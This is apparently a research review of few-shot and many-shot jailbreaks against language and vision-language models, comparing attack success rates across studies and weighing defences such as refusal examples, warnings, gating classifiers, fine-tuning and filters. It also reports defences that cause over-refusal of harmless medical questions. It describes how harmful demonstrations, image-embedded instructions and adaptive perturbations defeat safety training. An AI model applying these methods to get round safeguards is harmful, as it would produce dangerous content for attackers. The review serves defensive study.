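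The severity of the request mattered here too. The attack succeeded in 75% of attempts on requests about harassment, but in only about 3% of attempts on requests about drugs or violence. Each category contained only two to four requests, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the large difference supports the idea that the choice of requests explains much of the disagreement over GPT-5.4.

### Ten OpenAI models

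Polyakov and Kuznetsov also tried the recast attack on ten OpenAI models, again with five harmful requests. The last column shows how many of the five succeeded at least once.

| Model | Attempts | Success rate | Requests answered at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 161 | 14.3% | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 154 | 14.9% | 5 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 pro | 175 each | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 167 | 4.2% | 3 |
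| GPT-5.2 | 170 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 pro | 175 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 172 | 1.7% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 pro | 175 | 0% | 0 |

Six of the ten models never gave a harmful answer. Newer models were mostly safer, but GPT-5.1 gave seven harmful answers where GPT-5 had given none in a similar number of attempts, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The apparent decline in safety from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is much less certain because it rests on three successful attacks. If the two models were equally vulnerable, all three would occur on the same model by chance about a quarter of the time.

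Polyakov and Kuznetsov's data do not support dividing the models sharply into "robust" and "fragile" groups, as they do. For the models with no successful attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.2%, which is above the rate they measured for GPT-5.4. Even a low rate does not make a model safe. The three successful attacks on GPT-5.4 were on three different requests, so a persistent attacker could have got answers to most of the five requests.

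The survey's 1.7% success rate for GPT-5.4 is far below the 24% on HarmBench, although the paper describes both tests as using the same optimised attack. The two tests used different requests, and the survey may also have pooled strong versions of the attack with weak ones, since the paper's later analysis refers to several variants. The survey is therefore more useful for comparing OpenAI's models with each other than for estimating how often the best version of the attack works. It included no images and no models from other companies.

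### What safety training covers

Polyakov and Kuznetsov conclude that OpenAI has trained its models to resist harmful examples in the familiar form, but that this training does not fully extend to the unfamiliar one. *Jailbroken*, the 2023 study of attacks on GPT-4 and Claude, called the general problem mismatched generalisation. A model can understand many kinds of input that its safety training never included, and on those it may follow instructions instead of refusing.

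The jump from 0% to 58% fits this explanation well, because only the form of the examples changed. However, the researchers could see only the model's replies, which would look the same if OpenAI ran a separate filter that detected the plain version of the attack. Polyakov and Kuznetsov also suggest that attention heads which continue patterns override the refusal, but they call this speculation because they could not look inside the model.

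*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models without using demonstrations. It combined 272 harmful goals with six ways of framing a request, such as a story or an academic analysis. It also varied the accompanying picture and whether the instruction was typed or drawn in an image, which gave 16,320 prompts per model. When only the framing changed, the overall jailbreak success rate differed by more than 40 percentage points between the most and least effective framings.

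Some models were far more consistent across framings than others. The gap between framings was 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Average attack success rates ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 was also the judge, which may have favoured it, but judging errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

A model's generation and size do not reliably predict these results. The attacks succeeded 59.5% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 19.8% on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, which is about the same size. But they succeeded 62.0% of the time on Qwen3-VL-Plus, a commercial model from the same developer. Differences in safety training are the most plausible cause, although Wang and colleagues did not compare how the developers trained the models.

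### From text to pictures

If refusals depend on the form of a request, they may also weaken when part of the request is a picture. Azulay and colleagues tested this with text and picture versions of the same attacks and concluded that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to images. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more vulnerable to a visual code than to a written one, but the other results were more mixed. The table shows success rates for the codes and for riddles whose solutions reveal the request.

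| Model | Written code | Visual code | Written riddle | Visual riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% | 67.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 24.5% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

Across all four kinds of attack and six models, the study allows 23 comparisons between a picture version and a text version. The picture version succeeded more often in 11 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more vulnerable to pictures in one attack and to text in another, so its refusals are not simply weaker for images.

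Models misread the visual riddles more often than the written ones, and a model that cannot solve a riddle cannot answer the request hidden in it. A low success rate today may therefore reflect trouble interpreting pictures as much as good safety training. Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may become more effective as models get better at interpreting pictures.

*MMJailBench* separates two ways a picture could affect an attack. Attacks succeeded 40.6% of the time when the instruction was drawn inside an image, compared with 50.7% when it was typed. The difference remained after Wang and colleagues excluded responses in which the model had misunderstood the request. But adding a relevant picture to a request raised the success rate by 8 to 13 percentage points, while adding a blank one raised it by only about two. Pictures of authorisation documents had the largest effect, perhaps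 because they make a request look legitimate.

Older open models were more sensitive to the mere presence of an image. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report that adding a blank picture to harmful text raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28%. They found that the model's internal activity differed between harmless requests, harmful requests it refused and harmful requests it answered. Its answers to harmful requests often included a safety warning. They conclude that the model still detects the harm, but the image shifts its internal state away from the one that leads to refusal.

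None of these three studies used harmful demonstrations. The best available comparison for few-shot attacks is Zhang and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4. Eight demonstrations raised the log-odds of success by about 1.5 in both the image attack and the text attack, so demonstrations with pictures weakened the model's refusals no more than text ones did.

### Why developers keep in-context learning

Developers could in principle stop few-shot jailbreaks by preventing a model from learning from its prompt, but users rely on that ability. A company might, for example, show a model 30 customer complaints labelled with the correct department and then ask it to sort new ones, which the model could not do reliably if it ignored the examples.

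In Zhang and colleagues' framework, a developer can keep the harmful mode from taking over in three ways: make that mode less likely from the start, allow fewer demonstrations, or reduce the effect of each one. The first requires retraining. Zhang and colleagues reject the second because it would undermine the model's ability to generalise from examples. They also reject deleting suspicious demonstrations, since this could disrupt the meaning of the remaining prompt. They argue both points on principle and did not measure how much either change would reduce the model's usefulness.

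This explains why the weakness is hard to remove completely, but not why only some models have it, since all of them learn from examples. A model can keep its in-context learning and still resist the attack if it refuses whenever the target query is harmful. Dai and Patel saw Llama copy the format of its demonstrations and still refuse the request. The six OpenAI models on which the attack never succeeded may do the same, although Polyakov and Kuznetsov did not check how well those models learn harmless tasks from examples.

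Better refusals need not make a model less helpful. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests published with the model, GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is less likely to refuse harmless ones. This finding concerns refusals in general, so it does not show that resistance to harmful demonstrations can be improved without making a model less helpful.

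### Have the best models largely fixed it?

Developers have probably made the plain version of the attack less effective. In 2023, ten plain demonstrations were enough to jailbreak Vicuna on most requests. In 2026, GPT-5.4 refused all 50 requests that followed plain demonstrations, and six other OpenAI models resisted even a version designed to get round their training. A published attack with a recognisable format is also among the easiest to train against. Adversa told OpenAI about its recast version of the attack before publishing it, so OpenAI may already have made that version less effective too.

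Developers now look for such weaknesses on a large scale. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. It says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, takes measures against it and retests the model. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of cyberattack jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

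OpenAI tested whether Astra had learned to resist only the attacks it had seen in training. One set of tests used fixed prompts, half of them from an automated attacker that had not helped produce the training data. In another, attackers could read the model's replies and adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models in both. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional filters it uses in its products, so the results reflect the model's own resistance. However, the comparison somewhat favours Astra, because the fixed prompts came from attackers instructed to break the earlier models.

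It is unclear how much of this applies to few-shot jailbreaks. The system card does not describe any of these jailbreak tests as few-shot or many-shot, although some of the automated attackers' prompts may have contained demonstrations. Its separate test of harmful requests that combine images and text shows a general improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, apart from a decline on hateful content that was not statistically significant. OpenAI does not mention demonstrations in that test either.

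The plain attack could also work again with more demonstrations. Adversa's plain prompts contained three harmful demonstrations. On Claude 2.0, an attack that failed with five worked with hundreds, because safety training had mainly lowered the initial chance of success, and adding demonstrations still raised it. Polyakov and Kuznetsov did not test longer plain prompts on GPT-5.4.

Resistance also does not always improve from one release to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in its two GPT-6.2 models and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Polyakov and Kuznetsov tested those models, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so their results cannot show whether harmful demonstrations still work on the strongest models available in December 2026.

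## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Developers can add protective text to a prompt, train the model to resist the attack, or screen what users send. A written warning, fine-tuning, and a filter combined with safe examples have each more than halved the success rate of harmful demonstrations in at least one experiment. Few of these experiments included an attacker who knew about the defence. When Zhang and colleagues tested such an attacker, the success rate recovered most of the drop the defence had caused.

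### Examples of refusal

In-context defence uses demonstrations to encourage a model to refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues proposed it in the same paper as their In-Context Attack. In every conversation, the developer puts one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's message. The developer can generate the refusals by giving a safety-trained model the same requests without any attack.

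Putting two example refusals in the prompt worked well against some jailbreaks that contain no demonstrations. One such jailbreak appends a string of characters that the GCG method computed on other models. The refusals cut its success rate from 60% to 4% on Vicuna and from 21% to 0% on Llama 2. In another jailbreak, PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Its success rate fell from 20% to 2% on GPT-4, but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna.

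Wei and colleagues also let the attacker compute the GCG string with the refusals already in the prompt. Against this attacker, two refusals lowered the average success rate on three open models from 65% to 40%, but the rate on Vicuna was still 75%.

The measured side effects are small. Two example refusals added 2% to Vicuna's running time and lowered its average on GLUE, a collection of language tests, from 70.3 to 69.8. GPT-4's average rose slightly. But these tests contain few requests that resemble harmful ones, so they don't measure whether a defended model would refuse harmless requests such as a novelist's question about poisons.

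Refusals gave less protection against harmful demonstrations. The table shows how often the In-Context Attack succeeded on Vicuna, according to the later version of the paper.

| Refusals in the prompt | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 harmful demonstrations | 10 harmful demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

If each refusal supplied a fixed amount of counter-evidence, two refusals would lower the log-odds of success by about the same amount in every column. The reductions are about 2.2, 0.4 and 1.7, so simply adding up the evidence predicts the effect of refusals poorly here.

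The refusals' effect may have been limited because they came first, with the harmful demonstrations between them and the target query. Dai and Patel later found that harmful demonstrations have the most influence at the end of a prompt. Wei and colleagues suggest placing the refusals after the existing conversation.

Example refusals helped even less against a very long attack. When Anil and colleagues put them in front of a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations, the attack's success rate on requests for help with deception fell from 61% to 54%. In their main test, the same number of demonstrations succeeded 73% of the time without any defence. The 7-point drop is smaller than the 12-point gap between the two undefended results.

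### A written warning

A simple warning worked far better against the same attack. When Anil and colleagues added text before and after the prompt to caution the model against being jailbroken, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Results were similar for shorter attacks.

The two defences also differed in position, so this doesn't prove that warnings are better than examples. The refusals came only at the start, more than 200 exchanges before the target query, while part of the warning came at the end. Testing refusals at the end, or a warning only at the start, would separate the effect of position from the effect of the type of defence.

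Anil and colleagues left for later work the question of how much the warning reduces a model's usefulness. A model that receives a warning about jailbreaks with every question might mistake harmless prompts that contain many examples for attacks, such as 200 customer complaints with the correct department for each. The 2% figure is also for the standard attack, not one designed to overcome the warning.

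In an April 2024 post about the research, Anil and colleagues describe the successful method more broadly, as classifying and modifying a prompt before the model receives it. They write that Anthropic had already put some mitigations in place, which they do not specify, and was still studying how such methods affect usefulness.

### Combining examples with safety instructions

Many applications begin their prompts with a safety instruction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* that adding examples of good behaviour to such prompts can make a model less safe.

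They told the model either that it was a safe assistant (a "role prompt") or that its task was to give safe answers (a "task prompt"). They combined each prompt with either three ordinary exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, or three refusals of harmful requests. They then applied six well-known jailbreaks, none of which uses harmful demonstrations, to the requests in AdvBench. The table shows the share of responses that an automated judge rated safe.

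| Model | Role prompt | Role + ordinary examples | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + ordinary examples | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
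| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

Wang and colleagues' evidence supports their conclusion that examples weaken task prompts, but not their conclusion that examples strengthen role prompts. They report average gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points for role prompts, but these exclude the version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering, which the averages for task prompts include. With that model included, the average changes for role prompts are +0.1 points with ordinary examples and −0.9 with refusals. Across all four of the study's test sets, they are −0.6 and −0.9. For task prompts they are −3.0 and −4.0, with wide variation between models.

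The proposed explanation is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues argue that examples draw the model's attention away from a task prompt, while a role prompt benefits from coming at the start, but both prompts come at the start. Both also tell the model to refuse harmful requests, and the study used only one wording of each, so the results may depend on those wordings. A developer who wants to add refusals to an existing instruction should test the two together, especially on a model that reasons before answering.

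### A gate for prompts with pictures

Adding safe demonstrations to every prompt can make a model less useful. When Zhang and colleagues added eight to every input, the largest Qwen3-VL model's average score on standard benchmarks fell from 79.1 to 76.8. They therefore designed a gate that adds them only when an input looks risky. It works in four steps:

1. A small classifier gives the input and its context a score u between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a greater risk of a harmful response.
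2. If u is below a lower threshold, τₗ, the input goes to the model unchanged.
3. If u is between τₗ and an upper threshold, τᵤ, the software inserts safe demonstrations just before the target query.
4. If u is above τᵤ, the system can refuse straight away.

The software never deletes the user's own demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds by training, minimising

L = L_util + μL_rob

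where L_util measures errors on harmless questions and L_rob measures how far the replies to harmful inputs are from safe ones. The weight μ sets the balance between the two. At the default of 0.7, the image attack succeeds 25.6% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, and the model's average benchmark score is 71.5. Raising μ to 1.0 lowers the success rate to 23.8% but also lowers the benchmark score to 70.1.

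A hard threshold gives this kind of training nothing to work with, because a tiny change in the threshold usually changes no decision at all. During training, the researchers therefore replace the rule for adding demonstrations with a smooth function,

g(u) = σ(10(u − τₗ)) × σ(10(τᵤ − u))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the thresholds were 0.3 and 0.8, g would be about 0.85 for a score of 0.55, 0.5 for a score of 0.3, and 0.12 for a score of 0.1. Once training ends, the sharp thresholds return.

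The table compares the gate with other defences on Qwen3-VL-8B. The few-shot attack uses eight harmful demonstrations with perturbed images, and FigStep writes the request inside a picture. AdaShield adds a defensive instruction suited to the input. ECSO turns the picture into text when necessary, so that the model's text-based safety training applies.

| Defence | Few-shot image attack | FigStep | Average benchmark score |
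|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 15.0% | 72.1 |
| In-context defence | 43.0% | 12.8% | 71.6 |
| Safe demonstrations on every input | 38.1% | 11.4% | 70.3 |
| AdaShield | 36.4% | 8.5% | 70.8 |
| ECSO | 31.3% | 14.0% | 69.7 |
| Gate | 25.6% | 7.5% | 71.5 |

The gate lowered the few-shot attack's success rate to about the 26.3% that Zhang and colleagues had measured without demonstrations. This removed most of the increase that the demonstrations had caused, but the model still answered about a quarter of the requests.

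Most of the protection came from the safe demonstrations. The gate sent 75% of harmful inputs to the middle band, refused 25% outright and let 0.3% through unchanged. With refusals alone, the attack succeeded 46.8% of the time. These figures imply that safe demonstrations cut the success rate from about 62% to 34% among the inputs the gate did not refuse.

The gate's advantage over adding safe demonstrations to every input is harder to explain. With its refusals switched off, the gate still had a lower attack success rate (34.9% against 38.1%), even though it can't have added demonstrations to more inputs. The two methods probably used different demonstrations or put them in different places, and this difference may matter as much as the gating.

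### An attacker who targets the gate

Zhang and colleagues then tested an attacker who also perturbs the input to lower the classifier's score. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the image attack's success rate rose from 25.6% to 32.2% with the smallest extra perturbation and to 46.8% with the largest. The attacker regained about two-thirds of the success rate lost to the gate on this model, and 80% to 85% on the other four models tested. A classifier made more robust to such changes brought the rate on Qwen3-VL-8B back down to 40.8%. The test included no attacks adapted to the other defences, so it does not show which of them would best resist such attacks.

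Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a fixed set of safe examples may not counter harmful examples from many categories, and they show a case with four categories in which every defence they tried failed. They could have matched the safe examples to the type of harm, but decided against it because the classifier would become more complex and require more resources to train.

The gate adds 9% to 18% to the response time, and the relative increase is smallest on the largest model. Its effect on usefulness is less certain than the benchmark scores suggest. The eight benchmarks cover skills such as reading diagrams and solving maths problems, but none is designed to test learning from demonstrations, which the gate is meant to preserve. The classifier's harmless training examples were all questions about everyday photographs, so a harmless prompt with a dozen medical scans might be unusual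 enough to trigger the defence.

### Medical models that refuse too much

The downside for harmless requests was much clearer in *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations* (Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani, 2025), which tested two versions of LLaVA-Med, an open model that answers questions about medical images. The study paired 660 test images with both ordinary clinical questions and harmful ones, such as how to use a scan for insurance fraud. For the defence, language models generated questions and answers about similar images, so doctors didn't have to write them.

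The table shows the effect of adding only refusals to the prompt.

| Refusals in the prompt | Version 1: harmful requests answered | Version 1: harmless questions refused | Version 1.5: harmful requests answered | Version 1.5: harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 2.1% | 61.5% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 30.6% | 44.8% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 22.8% | 42.6% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 21.3% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 4.7% |
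| 16 | 32.6% | 6.3% | 47.3% | 4.7% |

With two refusals in its prompt, version 1 refused almost a third of ordinary clinical questions, which would make it nearly useless to a hospital. It still distinguished harmful questions from harmless ones. A random filter would have to refuse about 76% of harmless questions to reduce harmful answers as much. Version 1.5 refused few additional harmless questions but still answered more than 40% of harmful ones.

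Xue and colleagues conclude that using more demonstrations relieves the over-refusal problem. On version 1, however, increasing the number of refusal demonstrations from four to 16 also raised the share of harmful requests answered from 13% to 33%, so the longer prompt may have made the model refuse fewer requests of every kind. The judging method adds to the doubt because it counted any response without a refusal keyword, such as "sorry", as an answer, which would include any nonsense the model produced because of a long prompt.

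Xue and colleagues also mixed refusals with helpful answers to ordinary clinical questions. With four demonstrations in total, they could trade safety against over-refusal by changing the proportions. Putting the refusals last gave the strongest defence but the most over-refusal, while putting them first gave almost no protection. Random order fell in between, and they chose it as their default. The effect of order agrees with Dai and Patel's finding.

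The defence also reduced the success of perturbed images and computed strings of text. Xue and colleagues found that optimising an image perturbation made less progress when the prompt contained refusals, but they allowed at most 20 optimisation steps, and more steps might make the attack more successful. None of the attacks used harmful demonstrations, so the study gives clearer evidence of the drawbacks of using refusals with a multimodal model than of how well they would stop a few-shot jailbreak.

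### Training on the attack

Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse even when its prompt is full of harmful demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some contained many harmful or insulting replies and ended with a proper one, and the training rewarded only that final reply. Others, included to preserve the model's normal abilities, were ordinary conversations or number puzzles that it had to solve from examples.

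They combined this with a simple cleaning step, in which the company running the model deletes any real role markers from the user's text. An attacker then has to invent markers for the fake dialogue. The table shows the share of replies judged inappropriate, averaged over two automated judges. Three tests used 48 demonstrations, and the test on the third set of harmful requests used 28.

| Test | Original model, real markers | Original model, invented markers | Fine-tuned, real markers | Fine-tuned, invented markers |
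|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Input cleaning alone stopped nearly all the harmful answers but left most of the insults. Fine-tuning stopped nearly all of both without input cleaning. It can therefore protect an open model that other people run, although anyone with the weights can remove the protection with further training.

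Fine-tuning did little measured harm to the model's usefulness. On a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, the fine-tuned model refused less often than the original. It did as well as the original on a task it could learn only from examples. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In long harmless conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often, apparently because the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that training on more varied conversations would reduce the problem.

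These results are much better than those of Anil and colleagues, whose fine-tuning increased the number of demonstrations the attack needed but didn't make each further demonstration less effective. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented markers in their training examples, but prompt length could also explain the difference. Anil and colleagues trained their model on attacks with up to ten demonstrations and tested it with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 49 harmful demonstrations and tested with no more than 48. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to resist attacks of the lengths it was trained on, but not that the resistance extends to much longer ones.

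They estimate that the first set of harmful requests would begin to succeed again at around 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens. That is four times the context window they assumed but well within Llama 3.1's actual limit, so an attacker could send a prompt that long.

The tests with invented markers cover an attacker who knows about the input cleaning. However, the experiments did not include demonstrations chosen to defeat the fine-tuned model, even though Zheng and colleagues had found computer-selected demonstrations far more effective than random ones. The experiments also covered only text. A developer could train a vision-language model the same way, with pictures in the demonstrations, but the Llama results don't show how well that would work.

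Some other changes to the model were less promising. Ackerman and Panickssery tried altering its internal activations to mark which text came from the user and which from the assistant. Small changes had no effect on the attack, and larger ones disrupted normal use. They also trained the model to predict the harmful replies in the fake dialogue, which made it much more resistant to the attack. They abandoned this method because it might have taught the model to give such replies itself.

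### Filters and limits on what users can send

A filter outside the model can block harmful requests before they reach the model, or harmful replies before they reach the user. The classifier in Zhang and colleagues' gate filters requests, and their tests show the trade-off. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, changing the score at which the classifier flagged an input had these effects.

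| Score needed to flag an input | Harmful inputs missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 12.7% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.6 | 6.3% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 19.7% | 0% |

A false alarm rate of 2.4% can produce far more false alarms than correct detections, because most real requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then in a million requests the filter catches 967 of the 1,000 harmful ones but also flags about 24,000 harmless ones, or about 25 for every harmful one it catches. Refusing every flagged request would annoy many users, which is a good reason to use a milder response in uncertain cases, such as adding extra safe demonstrations.

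A filter on replies can judge each reply without seeing the harmful demonstrations, so they can't influence its decision. But it makes the same kinds of mistake as the automated judges researchers use to score attacks, and it either delays the reply or risks cutting it off partway through.

Companies could also stop programmers from writing the assistant's earlier turns, but this would remove a convenient way to show a model the desired format and probably wouldn't stop the attack. Claude 2.0 accepted fake dialogues with unusual labels, and GPT-5.4 was slightly easier to jailbreak when all the demonstrations came in a single turn. Deleting real role markers from users' text has a smaller drawback, but it may protect larger models less well than it does the small Llama, since larger models may be better at understanding invented markers.

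A shorter context window would rule out attacks with hundreds of demonstrations. Anil and colleagues call this the simplest complete solution to many-shot jailbreaking, but reject it because users would lose the benefits of long inputs. A shorter window would also do little against few-shot attacks, because as few as four demonstrations can be effective, and they would still fit.
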